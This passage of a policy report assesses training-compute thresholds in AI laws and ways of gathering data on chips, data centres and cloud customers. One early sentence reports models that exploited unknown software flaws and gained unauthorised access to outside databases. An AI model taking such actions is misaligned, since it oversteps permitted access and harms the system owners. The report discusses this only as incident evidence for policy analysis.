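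Incidents have the advantage of being real harm, or close to it. *Trust but Verify* mentions models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But the number of incidents depends on how many people use a model. If one model has 100 million users and 10 incidents, and another has 1 million users and 5 incidents, the second has 50 times as many incidents per user. Investigators also often can't name the model involved. Puri cites the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023, but notes that reports of such attacks rarely disclose which models the attackers used.

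California's incident reports won't fill this gap. Developers must report critical incidents involving models above the threshold, but the law only encourages them to report incidents involving other models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers also narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, which leaves out many near misses. The state's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't be able to tell how risk varies with training compute, even among the models the law covers.

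General capability indices, which combine scores from many tests, cover far more models, including open-weight ones. They leave out a model's safeguards and how it tends to behave, and they can miss a narrow skill such as designing proteins. They could also make thresholds look better than they are, because general ability tends to rise with training compute. An analyst who measures danger by general ability has already assumed much of what the test was meant to find out. The scores also aren't very independent of each other. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results came from METR's programme, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of them.

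### What selective testing can hide

Suppose that a country has 100 models, of which 20 are above the threshold. Regulators test all 20 and find that 8 are dangerous. They test only 10 of the 80 models below the threshold and find that 2 are dangerous. The share that the threshold catches then depends on the 70 models that nobody has tested:

| Dangerous models among the 70 | All dangerous models | Share caught |
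|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80% |
| 14, the same rate as among the 10 tested | 24 | 33% |
| All 70 | 80 | 10% |

The threshold catches 80% of the models known to be dangerous. That share holds for all dangerous models only if every untested model is safe, but a fifth of the tested models below the threshold were dangerous.

Whether the ten models are typical of the other 70 depends on how regulators chose the ten. If they picked the models that looked most worrying, the other 70 are probably safer. If developers volunteered their models, developers with doubts about theirs would have held them back, and the rate among the 70 could be above 20%.

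Regulators could exclude the 33% case by choosing some of the 70 at random and testing them. If 14 are dangerous, the chance that *n* random tests find none of them is

(56 ÷ 70) × (55 ÷ 69) × (54 ÷ 68) × … , with *n* factors

This probability is 5.2% after 12 tests and 4.0% after 13, so if all 13 tests came out safe, they would exclude the 33% case at the usual 5% level. If one tested model were dangerous, regulators would need 20 tests in total to exclude that case. The number of tests needed hardly depends on the number of untested models. With thousands instead of 70, ruling out a 20% rate would take 14 safe results.

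Excluding that one case shows little, though, because 13 safe results are still barely compatible with 13 dangerous models among the 70, in which case the threshold would catch only 35% of dangerous models. Regulators would need 24 safe results to show that it catches at least half of them, and 67 to show that it catches 80%. These figures hold only if the tests are perfect. If a test detects only half of the dangerous models it is used on, excluding the 33% case takes about twice as many safe results.

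### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and to base the choice of safety measures mostly on later tests. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to protect the model against theft, and a cloud company can check it without seeing how the model works. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations and about $7 million for one of 10²⁵.

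Compute is an imprecise measure of risk. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is tight. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the noise in each were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for the same reason that a compute threshold should not determine whether a company may go ahead with something risky.

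Later tests can correct a threshold's false positives but not its false negatives, because the models it misses never get tested. In the example above, if evaluations recognise 90% of the dangerous models they examine, the whole process would find 72% of dangerous models with a threshold that catches 80% of them, but only 30% with one that catches 33%. Heim and Koessler's case therefore depends on false negatives being rare or on other rules dealing with them. The EU's power to designate models is one such rule, but the Commission can use it only for a model that someone has noticed.

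*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on the grounds that a false alarm does less harm than having no rule. If crossing a threshold only means registering with the government, a company flagged unnecessarily has to do some paperwork, whereas without the rule the government would know much less about frontier models. This is a good argument for registration but a weaker one for Illinois's yearly audits, which cost more, although a company with over $500 million in revenue can presumably afford them.

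### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that small models keep improving. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Much of this progress comes from better data and training methods, which compute thresholds do not measure. Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number.

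The comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare size rather than compute. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³. The smaller model used more compute here, so a compute threshold would rank the two correctly. The broader point still holds, since Heim and Koessler themselves expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

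Researchers disagree about whether and how regulators should adjust compute thresholds. Regulators could lower a threshold as algorithms improve, so that it keeps covering the same capabilities, but this would bring in more small developers. Even a fixed threshold will cover many more models over time. The median forecast in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler would let regulators raise or lower the threshold as they learn which models are risky.

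Hooker would instead tie the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year, and use an index of several measures rather than compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also suggests dynamic thresholds. Cohere develops models and Hooker led its research arm, so the company had an interest in the outcome. A percentile keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it isn't tied to danger. If 30 of 100 models are dangerous and the rule covers only the top tenth, it misses at least 20 of them. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what others released.

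Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them, and some would use them only with more direct measures of risk. It suggests looking at thresholds that combine compute with test results. A law that covers only models with both high compute and dangerous test results would cause fewer false alarms than a compute threshold alone, but would miss at least as many dangerous models. A law that covers models meeting either condition would miss fewer, but someone would have to test the small models.

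By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition. The department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the rule is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all favour compute. The department must also consider recent evidence, but the law's list of considerations does not require it to estimate how many dangerous models the definition misses.

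### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier in 2025, but GPT-5 was the more capable model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended thresholds by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. It is no longer safe to assume that the more capable model used more training compute, even when both models come from the same company.

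The reversal doesn't show that a threshold missed GPT-5. The EU's threshold would have covered it if it used at least about half as much compute as GPT-4 is estimated to have used. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might not have. If GPT-4.5 had used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 had used 6 × 10²⁵ (both invented figures), California's threshold would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model. OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but it would not have had to publish the report on GPT-5 that is required for each new frontier model.

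A model's total also depends on which compute is counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added around 1% and the most they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. That advice is outdated now that so much of developers' progress comes from later training. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The preamble to the EU AI Act also mentions compute used to generate synthetic data, so the same model could have a higher total under the Act than under California law.

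### Open-weight and small models

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight Chinese models trail the leading closed models by only four to seven months, although the Institute for Progress estimates that the leading Chinese developers have about a sixteenth as much compute as their American rivals. If training runs differ by the same factor, the Chinese counterpart of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run like Grok 4's would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. So if a closed frontier model is dangerous, an open model exempt from California's reporting rules could have the same abilities within months.

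An open-weight model that matches a closed model months later may be more or less dangerous than the closed model was. Defenders will have had those months to fix the flaws that the closed model could exploit, and Heim and Koessler argue that a capability can become less risky as society adapts. But an open-weight model runs on the user's own machines, where the developer can't watch for misuse or cut anyone off.

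Puri looks at much smaller models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard of over 5,000 open models, the model size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. Puri then simulates the computing needed to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, modelled on real cases. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would be enough for any of them. The simulation tests whether the hardware is fast enough, and Puri concedes that models of this size are not yet fully proven to be able to carry out the campaigns well.

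Lowering compute limits would not solve this problem. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or filtering spam, needs more computing than any of the simulated campaigns. Those figures cover whole workloads rather than language model training, so they are more relevant to chip controls than to the EU's threshold. But they suggest that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also catch many harmless users.

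The law that New York's governor signed in December 2025 also covered smaller models distilled from frontier models if they cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The final version of the law defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ figure, according to Mondaq. A distillation rule targets the models most likely to inherit dangerous abilities, but regulators would need to know which model a developer had distilled.

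### Biological models

Specialised biological tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Biden's order addressed this with its threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which one model was estimated to have crossed by mid-2024. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models, and researchers know little about how the tools' abilities grow with compute. A threshold might also cover too many laboratories, because so many could afford to train such a tool.

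The three state laws exclude these tools regardless of compute. They apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and suited to a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs proteins fails that definition even at 10²⁷ FLOP, so lowering the threshold would not bring it in. If such a tool turned out to be dangerous, the false negative would come from the definition, not the threshold. Nobody can count these false negatives without testing the tools themselves, because general language tests do not measure what they can do.

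### Compute spent when a model runs

A user can often get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Neither changes the model's training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computation could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach".

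Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, including fine-tuning and better ways of using a finished model, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. On that basis, a model trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like an unimproved one trained with 10²⁶. They suggest that regulators allow for future improvements by setting thresholds about ten times lower than they otherwise would. They also expect the gains to have limits and to help large models too, in which case the ranking of models by training compute would change less than the models' abilities.

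The gains from running a model for longer are also limited. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computation might not be able to make good use of most of it. The extra computation must also be paid for again with each task, which would make it impractical for a fraudster sending millions of messages, but perhaps not for a group that needs to find one serious software flaw.

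Adding running compute to the legal threshold would be awkward, because a developer can't know in advance how much each customer will use. Evaluators face the same problem. A model may fail a hacking test with ten minutes of computation but pass with a week, so an evaluator who tries only the smaller budget could call a dangerous model safe. Costa notes that scores at a fixed budget can understate what systems can do and even change how they rank. In the four-way table, a verdict of "not dangerous" means little unless the evaluator states how much computation the model could use.

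## Collecting data on chips, data centres and cloud customers

Better records about hardware would make most of the estimates more precise, though they would not show how dangerous a model is. Six kinds of record could help. Several have only been outlined, so the table gives a plausible design for each.

| Record | What it contains | Who reports | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Serial number, owner, site and every transfer | Exporters, then each later owner | Chips exported after it starts | Up to a month |
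| Location checks | Whether a chip is at or near its approved site | Owners, inspectors or the chip itself | Exported chips with a working check | Seconds for a signal, months for an audit |
| Cloud customer checks | Customer, ultimate parent and computing power rented | Cloud companies | Rentals above a set size | Up to three months |
| Cluster reports | Owner, location and total computing power | Cluster owners | The largest clusters | Up to three months |
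| Data centre surveys | Power use and chips installed | Site operators | Sites above a set size | Up to a year |
| Customs matching | Sender, recipient, goods and quantity | Traders, through customs offices | Declared shipments | Weeks to months |

### What the November rule makes companies write down

The American rule of November 2026 already creates some of these records. BIS now receives licence applications for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and the four other countries on its list. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, but exporters must file monthly reports for them instead. According to the National Law Review, these reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product and its processing performance, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following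 month.

The rule also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, so the applications and reports form a partial register of advanced chips in those five countries. Chips that arrived before 19 November may be recorded only when someone transfers them. The listed fields do not include serial numbers, so although BIS could count the B200s that went to a Malaysian company, it could not tell from the reports alone whether a B200 in a server found in Shanghai was one of them.

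Other records concern the customers of foreign data centres. If a data centre can't or won't tell an exporter whether Chinese companies own or control any of its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a use that needs a licence, according to Holland & Knight. The February 2027 licence deadline applies to data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define this phrase, though it may well mean more than the rule's general limit of about 750 H100s. Exporters who rely on the exemption for recommender systems must also file information.

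By spring 2027 BIS could therefore have the best list yet of large Chinese rentals outside the United States, but the list would not be public. The rule also ended an older source of information, a scheme in which several agencies reviewed data centre operators before BIS admitted them as approved customers. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may still change.

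### A register of chips

Manufacturers already hold the first record a register would need, which is who first bought each machine. Gigabyte could use the Shanghai rack's serial number to trace it to a Malaysian customer, but had no record of what happened to the rack after that. Under a register, every later owner would have to report selling or moving the machine.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill would not require this. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants the record-keeping to be compulsory, partly because the records could also help verify a future treaty on AI.

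A register with serial numbers would be most useful for measuring smuggling. If investigators also collected serial numbers from machines in China, they could determine how many chips appear in both the diversion cases and the resale reports. Uncertainty about that overlap alone left the total anywhere from 282,000 to 1.63 million H100e.

Smugglers can copy a serial number onto another server, sell a server without reporting it, or register it to a front company. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a case from August 2025 in which prosecutors charged two people with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China. At least 21 shipments went through Singapore and Malaysia, and the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China instead of the stated end users. A register that recorded only the stated end users would have looked normal,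 but someone might have noticed the mismatch if it had also recorded who paid.

Companies' strongest objection is that a complete register would reveal their customers and order sizes to anyone who obtained it. The usual reply is that the government can keep individual entries secret and publish only totals by country. That is reasonable, but companies have had less reason to trust the government to keep entries secret since November, when a House committee published licence data that BIS normally keeps confidential.

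### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would mainly check that chips stay where their buyers said they would be. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the mechanism could be an inspection of the site, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip.

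These options produce very different evidence. A company's statement, for instance, tells the government only what the company chooses to report. The bill leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill would not force companies to build in tracking or a remote off switch, would accept some of their existing security practices, and would let the department waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness. The bill could therefore pass and still produce hardly any new data on chip locations.

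The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It had not become law by early December, when negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, also backed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing, though these might not include this bill (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

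A signal can limit a chip's location because no message travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a question that only one particular chip can answer, and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later. The message has spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

200,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,000 km

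If a chip replies quickly enough to a signal from Singapore, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres, a range that includes Johor but no part of mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion could have delayed it. A missing reply might mean that the chip is in China, or that its owner has switched it off or disconnected it from the internet. The method also fails if a smuggler can extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from another machine.

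People in the industry disagree about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not confirm this to reporters who asked. Lau and colleagues note that Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. This makes it harder to argue that no form of checking is feasible.

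The American government has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). A tracker could reveal a smuggling route that doesn't appear in any paperwork. But if officials track the most suspicious shipments, the share of those that reaches China will be much higher than the share of all chip exports that does, so analysts can't use it to estimate how many chips reach China overall.

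Cost to the government is a minor objection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or roughly 1% of BIS's budget each year. The more serious objection is that buyers would move to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The column adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

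Those Huawei sales were in China, where the US and Chinese governments both restrict American chips, so they are weak evidence of whether a Malaysian or Brazilian buyer would give up Nvidia over a location check. Huawei also has few chips to spare for export. The sponsors' main reply is that verification could allow the government to approve larger shipments to more countries, as an earlier text of the bill published by the House Select Committee on the CCP argues. Buyers might then prefer a chip with a location check to a long wait for a licence. The satellite comparison will become more relevant if Chinese manufacturers can supply large numbers of chips to foreign customers.

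Location checks would come too late to narrow the existing estimates of smuggling, because the chips that had reached China by the end of 2025 have no mechanism for them. If the bill passed in December 2026, the first requirements might not take effect until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until about the end of 2030, since the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. After that, analysts could base their estimates on the share of chips that failed their checks, which would be better than using a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

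### Inspecting 400 chips

Inspectors can estimate how many chips are missing without tracking all of them. Suppose that a register lists the advanced chips in a country, and inspectors pick 400 at random and look for each one. They fail to find 20. The estimated share missing is 20 ÷ 400 = 5%, and its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from 3.2% to 6.8%. If the register lists 100,000 chips, between about 3,200 and 6,800 are missing.

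The calculation assumes that each chip goes missing independently of the others, but chips are installed in servers, and whole servers go missing. If the 400 chips were in 100 servers with four chips each, and the 20 missing chips were five complete servers, the inspectors would have only 100 independent observations. The interval would be twice as wide, from about 1.4% to 8.6%. Inspectors would learn more from checking one chip in each of 400 servers.

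The inspections also have to be unannounced. The Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits, and Rehman points out that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The owner could also borrow machines to fill gaps. Surprise visits would hardly be possible in China itself. Members of the House have complained that American officials checking chipmaking equipment there need permission from the authorities, may wait weeks or months, and are escorted by security personnel.

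A chip may be missing because its owner moved it to another building, returned it for repair or put it in storage, or because the register contains a mistake. Suppose inspectors follow up the 20 missing chips and find eight at another of the owner's sites, four at a repair centre and three with a new local owner. The five still untraced are 1.25% of the sample, with an interval of about 0.5% to 2.6% if they went missing independently. They could be in China or a third country, or they could have been scrapped. Investigators would need further evidence, such as a shipping record or a serial number found in China, to call any of them smuggled.

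Inspectors may also make the opposite mistake, counting a server as present when the original has gone to China and a machine with a copied serial number has taken its place. A Chinese customer may also be using a correctly located chip over the internet, which no hardware inspection would reveal.

### Identifying cloud customers

Cloud companies are the only source for most of the data on remote use. A customer check records who signed the contract and which company ultimately owns the customer. A report of large rentals adds the amount of computing power and the dates. Noah Tan (2026) says in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so quarterly reports would miss little of that market.

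Journalists have uncovered several of these deals. Tan cites about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Shanghai company INF Tech used in Indonesia, and 15,000 B200s that Tencent rented from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. The House select committee cites about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia that Aolani Cloud was deploying for ByteDance. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, the three deals total about 133,000 H100e, or about an eighth of the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 for all Chinese rentals.

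Incomplete reports would still be useful. On the same assumptions as before, exact figures for every rental would narrow the interval for China's total compute by 25%. Exact figures for only half of the rented chips would narrow it by 18%, if the proportional error for the other half stayed the same. A reporting threshold of 750 H100s would also do little harm, because hiding a million H100e would take more than 1,300 rentals just below the threshold.

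Front companies are a greater danger than small rentals. According to the select committee, TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made nearly three million pieces of silicon for a Chinese design firm called Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. TSMC is a sophisticated company with a lot to lose, but it still failed to identify the real customer. Tan adds that customers can split their work among data centres and disguise their internet addresses. The November rule is meant to prevent this by counting linked data centres together and by covering foreign companies that train models for Chinese ones, but the cloud company still has to discover the connection.

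The rule also leaves out chips in the United States, which Chinese companies can legally rent. BIS has little power over these chips because selling one to a company operating in the United States is not an export. If foreign rentals become difficult, some Chinese customers may move to American data centres, and an analyst who counted only foreign rentals would wrongly conclude that they had stopped renting. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access to chips both in the United States and abroad. The House passed it in January 2026, but by May it had not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. If a court agreed that BIS needed one, it might strike down parts of the November rule, which would end the collection of customer records.

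Cloud companies object to the cost. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill could seriously disrupt compliance systems that companies have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. Tan warns that the burden could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Tan suggests applying strict checks to blacklisted companies and their affiliates, and auditing other customers only if they use more than a certain amount of compute. That would spare most customers, who use the cloud for things like video streaming and file storage.

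Privacy is a weaker objection to identity checks than to monitoring what customers compute. Cloud companies say they don't watch their customers' work, though they could, and reporting a customer's name and number of chips would not require them to do so. Several other arguments against cloud controls, including the risk of Chinese retaliation, are mainly about banning rentals. A government that only wanted to know how much Chinese companies rent could require reports and let the rentals continue. Allowing rentals would also preserve what Tan describes as a possible source of intelligence on Chinese developers, though customers who value secrecy might leave anyway.

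### Reports on large clusters

In September 2024 BIS proposed that American companies report their largest computing clusters every quarter, along with plans for very large training runs. The proposal covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. That much computing power takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. The proposal was based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

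These reports would have given the government a reliable count for sites such as Colossus 1, but very little information about the small cloud companies that probably make up much of Epoch AI's "Other" category. The November rule's limit for Chinese rentals is about a hundredth of the 2024 proposal's, so it applies to many companies that the proposal would not have covered.

Cluster reports would also narrow the estimate for Google DeepMind only modestly unless the form asked how Google divides its chips. The top of the interval is now 2.5 times the bottom, and without that question it would still be at least 2.1 times the bottom.

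A company could stay below the threshold by dividing a cluster or connecting its parts more slowly, though slower connections would make the cluster less useful for training. The strongest objection is that a central list of the most powerful AI sites would be valuable to rivals and foreign spies. Satellite images and planning documents already reveal many of the sites, so secrecy matters more for data on the chips inside them. BIS could keep that data confidential, but then outside researchers would be no better informed.

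### Surveys of power and capacity

Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. The two figures are much more informative together than alone. The same power supports about 1.75 times as many H100 equivalents if the chips are GB200s instead of H100s. A list of the installed chips would remove that uncertainty, and the power figure would show whether the list was plausible.

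Megaspeed's unexplained 50,000 chips illustrate how such a check might work. If they were all GB200s running at full load in Malaysia, they would need about 105 megawatts. A survey that found no sign of this demand would show that the chips weren't running there. It couldn't show whether they were in China or in a warehouse, because in either case they would use no electricity in Malaysia.

An operator could hide AI chips by overstating how much power its ordinary servers use, or list chips that had already left the site. Bills from the electricity company would be harder to falsify, but they would not cover power that a site generates itself. Operators may also not know what is inside their tenants' machines. A colocation company could report each tenant's power use, but the tenants would have to report their chips.

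Operators can reasonably object that competitors could use their capacity figures to work out their costs and spare space. A ministry could keep each site's figures confidential and publish regional totals, which would be enough to estimate a country's compute. Total power would not show who uses the capacity, so a country deciding whether to build a national cluster would also need to ask how much of it domestic customers were renting.

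### Matching customs records

Customs offices could compare their records of the same shipment instead of comparing yearly totals. The exporting country would share each shipment's sender, recipient, goods, quantity and ideally serial numbers, and the importing country would check that it arrived. If a server left Taiwan for Malaysia but never appeared in Malaysia's records, the offices would need to find out why. Some records would fail to match only because the goods were still in transit, so the offices would have to wait before drawing conclusions.

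Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule shows why such comparisons need import records as well as export records. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, reported that the rule also covered chips entering the country, but Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025) mentions only exports, transshipment and transit. The trade minister still had no list of importers in December 2026. The monthly reports under the November rule could now supply part of that list, if Washington shared them.

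Explaining the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for server trade would show whether that route matters for smuggling. It would not settle how many chips reach China illegally, and might not narrow the estimate. Even if the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would be smaller than the low end of Epoch AI's interval. To estimate the total, investigators would also need records from Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

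China has little reason to share its customs declarations, so the most practical arrangement would leave it out and match records among the countries that chips pass through on the way there. A false description can also defeat this check, because the records will match if the export and import papers both describe AI servers as ordinary computer parts. Traders may object that the exchange would expose their prices and suppliers, but customs offices can match serial numbers without exchanging prices.

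### What each record would reveal

Location checks and cloud customer checks complement each other best, because a location check can show that a chip has left Malaysia and a customer check can show who is using the chips that stayed. The last row of the table lists what none of the records would show.

| Record | Ownership | Location | Use | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November rule | Parties to new transactions and their parents | Stated destination | Large Chinese rentals abroad | Clues from licence files |
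| Chip register | Yes, if owners report resales | Stated site | No | Last reported owner |
| Location checks | No | Yes, approximately | No | Chips that have moved or stopped answering |
| Cloud customer checks | Of the customer, not always of the chips | Sometimes | Customer's identity and volume | No |
| Cluster reports | Yes, for the largest clusters | Yes | Only if the form asks | No |
| Data centre surveys | Only if tenants report | Yes | Only if tenants report | Power use that doesn't fit the chips listed |
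| Customs matching | Stated recipient | Country of arrival | No | Shipments that never arrive |
| **None of them** | **An owner behind a convincing front company** | **Smuggled chips already hidden in China** | **What the chips computed** | **Where an untraced chip went** |

Records of chips, data centres and cloud customers would not show whether a rented chip was training a model, or which one. A cloud company might report that a customer used 20,000 chips for three months, but the customer could have used them for one large training run, hundreds of experiments or answering users' questions. The developer's own logs would show how the chips were used.

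## Collecting data on models and opening government records

Developers log how they use their chips, and some laws already require them to give governments part of this information. Very little of this information becomes public. American export licence files are also secret, although they would let researchers answer several questions about chips.

### What developers already report

The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after they learn that it will. Developers of general-purpose models, including those below this threshold, must also document how much compute they used for training and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore already find out the training compute of many smaller models. The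 main gap is open-source models, which are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even if a summary gave the amount of text, an analyst would need the number of parameters to calculate training compute. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries. The office also asked some leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq doesn't mention training compute among the subjects.

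The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It is unclear whether the Commission had published a list by December 2026. Such a list would help with the 22 models whose status Epoch AI can't confirm. But it would not have to include compute figures, and the Commission can add models for other reasons, so being listed would not prove that a model had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP.

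The American state laws mostly produce information about safety practices. Chan and colleagues note that California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law doesn't require them to publish training compute. New York and Illinois largely follow California. If a report says that one of these laws required it, readers can infer that the model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Without that statement they can't, because developers also publish such reports voluntarily.

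### Publishing compute in ranges, with one way of counting

Developers could publish training compute in standard ranges, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If the boundaries match the legal thresholds, the range would show whether a model is above or below each one. Epoch AI's uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute, taken literally, covers parts of four such ranges. Publishing the correct range would rule out the other three without revealing the exact figure.

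If developers published compute ranges, researchers could tell which row each model belongs in in the table of dangerous and safe models, but not which column. They could also better study how compute relates to capability. Ranges for the closed systems that lack a compute figure in Costa's audit would raise the number of systems with both compute data and a METR time horizon from seven to 26, though none of them would be open-weight.

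Published ranges are comparable only if developers count the same things. For instance, the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters is below the EU threshold if its developer counts only pretraining compute, but above it if the developer also counts compute used for reinforcement learning or for generating its synthetic data.

A wider definition of training compute works much like a lower threshold, removing some false negatives but adding false alarms. Lawmakers may reasonably disagree about how wide the definition should be, so a good reporting form would list each component of compute separately. Regulators could then apply either the European or the Californian definition to the same figures. The form would also need a rule for shared synthetic data. If ten developers train on the same generated text, each could count all the compute used to produce it, count a tenth, or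 leave it out.

The EU has done some of this work. The European Commission (2025) organised a pool of outside experts, who produced six reports, including one on training compute thresholds. These reports informed the Commission's guidelines for developers. The EU and the American states still lack a shared definition.

### Testing a random sample below the threshold

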